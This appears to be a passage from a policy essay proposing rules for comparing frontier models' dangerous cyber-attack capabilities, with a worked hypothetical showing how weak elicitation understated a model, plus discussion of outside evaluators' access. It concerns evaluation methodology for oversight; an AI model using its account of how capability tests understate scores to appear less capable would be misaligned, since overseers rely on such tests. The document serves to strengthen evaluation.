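This standard comes closer to symmetric elicitation than any other existing one, but it has no legal force. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of propensity and trials with people, which provide most of the evidence for three of the four kinds of safety claim. It also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, although hacking tests usually involve agents.

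### A set of rules

The rules below fill the gap. The right-hand column gives an existing standard or practice for each rule, or the reason for the rule if none exists.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim before testing, including the version of each model, the attacker, the budget and the result that would refute it. | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends fixing objectives and registering plans in advance. McCaslin and colleagues ask what result would refute a conclusion. |
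| 2. Spend most effort where weak effort would favour the claimant. | New. It follows from the formula for the error in a measured difference. |
| 3. Elicit for safety tests at least as hard as for launch benchmarks. | New, but it extends the EU Code's duty to match the tools a model will have in use. |
| 4. Log the tuning effort for every model. | Existing standards ask for records of tuning. A separate log for the comparator is new. |
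| 5. Report scores at several budgets. | Dodge and colleagues proposed this for research, and AISI does it for hacking tests. |
| 6. Let the comparator's developer propose its settings. | New as a rule. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4. |
| 7. Have a rival or an outside body repeat the test. | The EU Code requires outside tests of single models. Repeating the comparison is new. |
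| 8. Call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget. | OpenAI's report on o3 described its evaluations as a lower bound, as Reed and colleagues note. |

Rule 1 includes the model version because companies have tested different versions. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic reported dangerous-capability results for Claude 3.5 only without safeguards, while Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Comparing those results would have shown little about which model was more dangerous.

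Rule 2 can be made exact. Suppose a lab claims that its model is less capable than a comparator. As before, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the measured scores of the lab's model and the comparator, *t*₂ is the comparator's true score, and *g*₁ is the lab's own elicitation gap. If testing can only understate a model, *t*₂ is at least *m*₂. The claim is then certain to be true whenever *m*₁ + *g*₁ is less than *m*₂, or

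*g*₁ < *m*₂ − *m*₁.

The lab therefore has to show that its own elicitation gap is smaller than the comparator's measured lead. It doesn't need to know the comparator's gap. If its model scores 30 and the comparator scores 45, the lab must rule out that better elicitation would add 15 points to its own model's score. More elicitation work on the comparator could widen the lead, but it can't make up for stopping early on the lab's own model.

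Luck and cheating can also inflate a score, and an inflated score for the comparator would help the lab's claim. The lab should therefore look for missed abilities in its own model and for comparator successes that came from luck or cheating. If it claims instead that its model is harder to attack, it should put most of its effort into attacking its own model and check that the attacks counted as successful against the comparator really worked.

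Outsiders can check Rule 3 by reading two of the lab's documents. If the launch announcement gives a programming score obtained with the lab's best harness and 50 million tokens per task, the hacking test should use a harness at least as good and a budget at least as large. A lab could comply by using a weaker harness or a smaller budget for its launch benchmarks, but it would then have to advertise a lower score.

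For Rule 4, the log should record the working days spent on each model, the number of set-ups tried, and how much the last round of tuning raised the score on practice tasks. McCaslin and colleagues include similar figures in their model answers, such as six researchers working for eight weeks. The gain from the last round is probably the most useful entry, because if an extra week of work added eight points, the testers stopped too early, whereas if it added half a point, the remaining gap may be small.

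Under Rule 6, a rival might propose weak settings for a hacking test so that its own model looks less dangerous. That would shrink the rival model's lead and make the lab's claim harder to establish, so the lab can't gain from it. In a test of resistance to attack, the rival would want its best filters and reasoning mode switched on, which would stop the lab from beating a stripped-down version of the rival's product. But the rival should only propose settings, and the testers should remain free to try others.

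### The rules applied to one claim

A hypothetical lab wants to write in the system card for its model A, "Our model is less capable at cyber attack than model B." Under Rule 1, it has to say who the attacker is. The EU Code's section on model theft describes a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation. The lab adopts this description and agrees to drop the claim if the difference between the models falls within the margin of error.

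The lab had already run a quick test with a basic harness and 10 million tokens per attempt. Model A solved 28% of the tasks and model B solved 45%.

Rule 3 requires the harness the lab used for its launch benchmarks, which raises A to 33%. Those benchmarks also allowed 50 million tokens, and with that budget A reaches 44% and B reaches 53%. An outside evaluator with access to both models then repeats the test and gets 46% for A and the same 53% for B. Finally, the lab trains A further on practice tasks, since a thief could do the same with stolen weights. This raises A to 50% and leaves B's lead at 3 points, down from 17.

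The completed report would look like this. All the scores come from the outside evaluator's test except the one after further training.

| | Model A (the lab's) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Without safeguards | Without safeguards |
| Who proposed the settings | The lab | B's developer |
| Set-ups tried on practice tasks | 40 | 15 |
| Staff time | 60 days | 20 days |
| Gain from the last round of tuning | 1 point | 2 points |
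| Successes discarded as cheating | 4% of attempts | 6% of attempts |
| Score with 2 million tokens | 21% | 37% |
| Score with 10 million tokens | 34% | 45% |
| Score with 50 million tokens | 46% | 53% |
| Score after further training | 50% | Not tested, because nobody but B's developer can train it |

The test has 200 tasks with five attempts each, and the difference between models A and B has a margin of error of ±6 points. The lab spent three times as long on A as on B, an imbalance in the right direction for this claim.

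These results don't support the original sentence. After further training, A trails by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. Training might raise B's score too, but nobody has tested that, so the lab can't rely on it. The budget is also too small to represent the attacker the lab named. B's lead shrank from 11 points to 7 when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. If it kept shrinking by 4 points with every fivefold increase, the models would score the same at about 840 million tokens. AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so an 840-million-token attempt might cost around $170, which a group with €1 million could easily afford. The trend may not continue that far, but the lab has no evidence that it would stop.

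The results still support a narrower claim: "Without further training, and with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, model A solved fewer of these 200 hacking tasks than model B (46% against 53%). Both scores were still rising, so both are lower bounds." A reader can use this to judge what an ordinary customer might do with each model if the safeguards failed, but not whether either model is safe.

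If the lab had published its first test, every number would have been correct. But the sentence about cyber attack would have rested on a 17-point lead, 14 points of which disappeared with a better harness, more tokens, a second tester and some training.

### Objections to the rules

Following these rules costs money. The invented test's 2,000 attempts would cost about $20,000 at AISI's average of $10 each. If the models don't change their approach to suit the budget, testers can work out the scores for smaller budgets by noting when each attempt succeeded, so a capability curve needs few extra runs. The eighty days of skilled work would probably cost more than the computing, and outside evaluators have less money than labs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.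 It would be sensible to apply the full rules only to comparisons that a lab uses to justify a release or weaken a safeguard. A lab that finds even this too expensive can publish its own model's scores and leave out the comparison.

Thorough elicitation can also produce dangerous material. A team that spends 60 days making a model better at hacking creates a good hacking tool, and publishing its prompts would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that labs leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Labs can protect trade secrets the same way. Most of the log is neither hazardous nor secret. For example, a rival or a criminal learns almost nothing from the fact that the lab tried 40 set-ups.

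Access to rivals' models is a harder problem. A lab can usually test a competitor's model only as a customer, subject to the product's filters, request limits, and terms of service, which may forbid jailbreaks or hacking tests. Under the EU Code, a company may not retaliate against independent evaluators for testing its model if they meet certain conditions. But this protects evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria, and a direct competitor may not be among them.

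OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the problem in 2025 by agreeing to test each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. If a rival refuses, an outside body with access to both models can run the comparison. If nobody has that access, the lab can still use the inequality for Rule 2, because a comparator's score is a lower bound on its capability even when filters and refusals reduce it. If the lab's own fully elicited model scores below a rival's filtered product, and no cheating inflated the rival's score, the lab's model is probably less capable. If the lab's model scores higher, the result doesn't show which model is more capable.

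Labs could also game the rules. A team could log 60 days of work by people with little hacking experience, count 40 nearly identical prompts as 40 set-ups, or choose tasks on which its model is weak. Rules about testing do not stop a determined cheat. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The best protection is the repeat test, because an outsider who quickly gets a much higher score exposes a padded log. This works only if the outsider is skilled, has enough time and can publish the result.

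The rules could also discourage disclosure. A lab that publishes its effort log exposes itself to more criticism than one that publishes nothing. Five of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's table had reported no elicitation, so voluntary rules would mostly bind the labs that already disclose the most. This is a reason to add at least the log to the EU Code's reporting requirements.

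### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Rule 7 depends on evaluators having more access than customers do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the middle, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, they have full access and can train the model further. An evaluator would need the highest level to repeat the last step in the invented test, where further training added 4 points to model A's score.

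Time matters as much as access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, short of the 20 business days in the EU Code. In a week, an evaluator could rerun a lab's test but would be unlikely to build a better harness.

Access improved in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now had access similar to its employees', which it compared to regulators stationing examiners inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set range of work. Transluce and Goodfire develop methods for examining how models work.

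People inside a company can check things that a published report can't show. They could find out whether the hacking team had the same harness as the team that prepared the launch benchmarks, how many set-ups the hacking team discarded, and whether it stopped because scores had levelled off or because the launch date had arrived. They could also try to beat the lab's score themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what their evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The EU Code lets a company delay findings from evaluators of a released model by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when publication would increase the danger.

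Even a small redaction could spoil a comparison. If a report gives both models' scores but leaves out one model's harness or token budget as confidential, readers can't tell whether the models got equal effort. The evaluator could address this without revealing trade secrets by stating which model got more effort and whether the difference favoured the company's claim.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to run the same test on their models with similar effort on each. Both companies would have to agree, and they might hesitate because an evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, as Charnock and colleagues warn. METR could reduce that risk by using separate teams for the two models, with a third person who sees only the scores and effort logs. But the teams may differ in skill, so METR would also need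 to have them test the same model, one that both can use, and check that they get similar scores.
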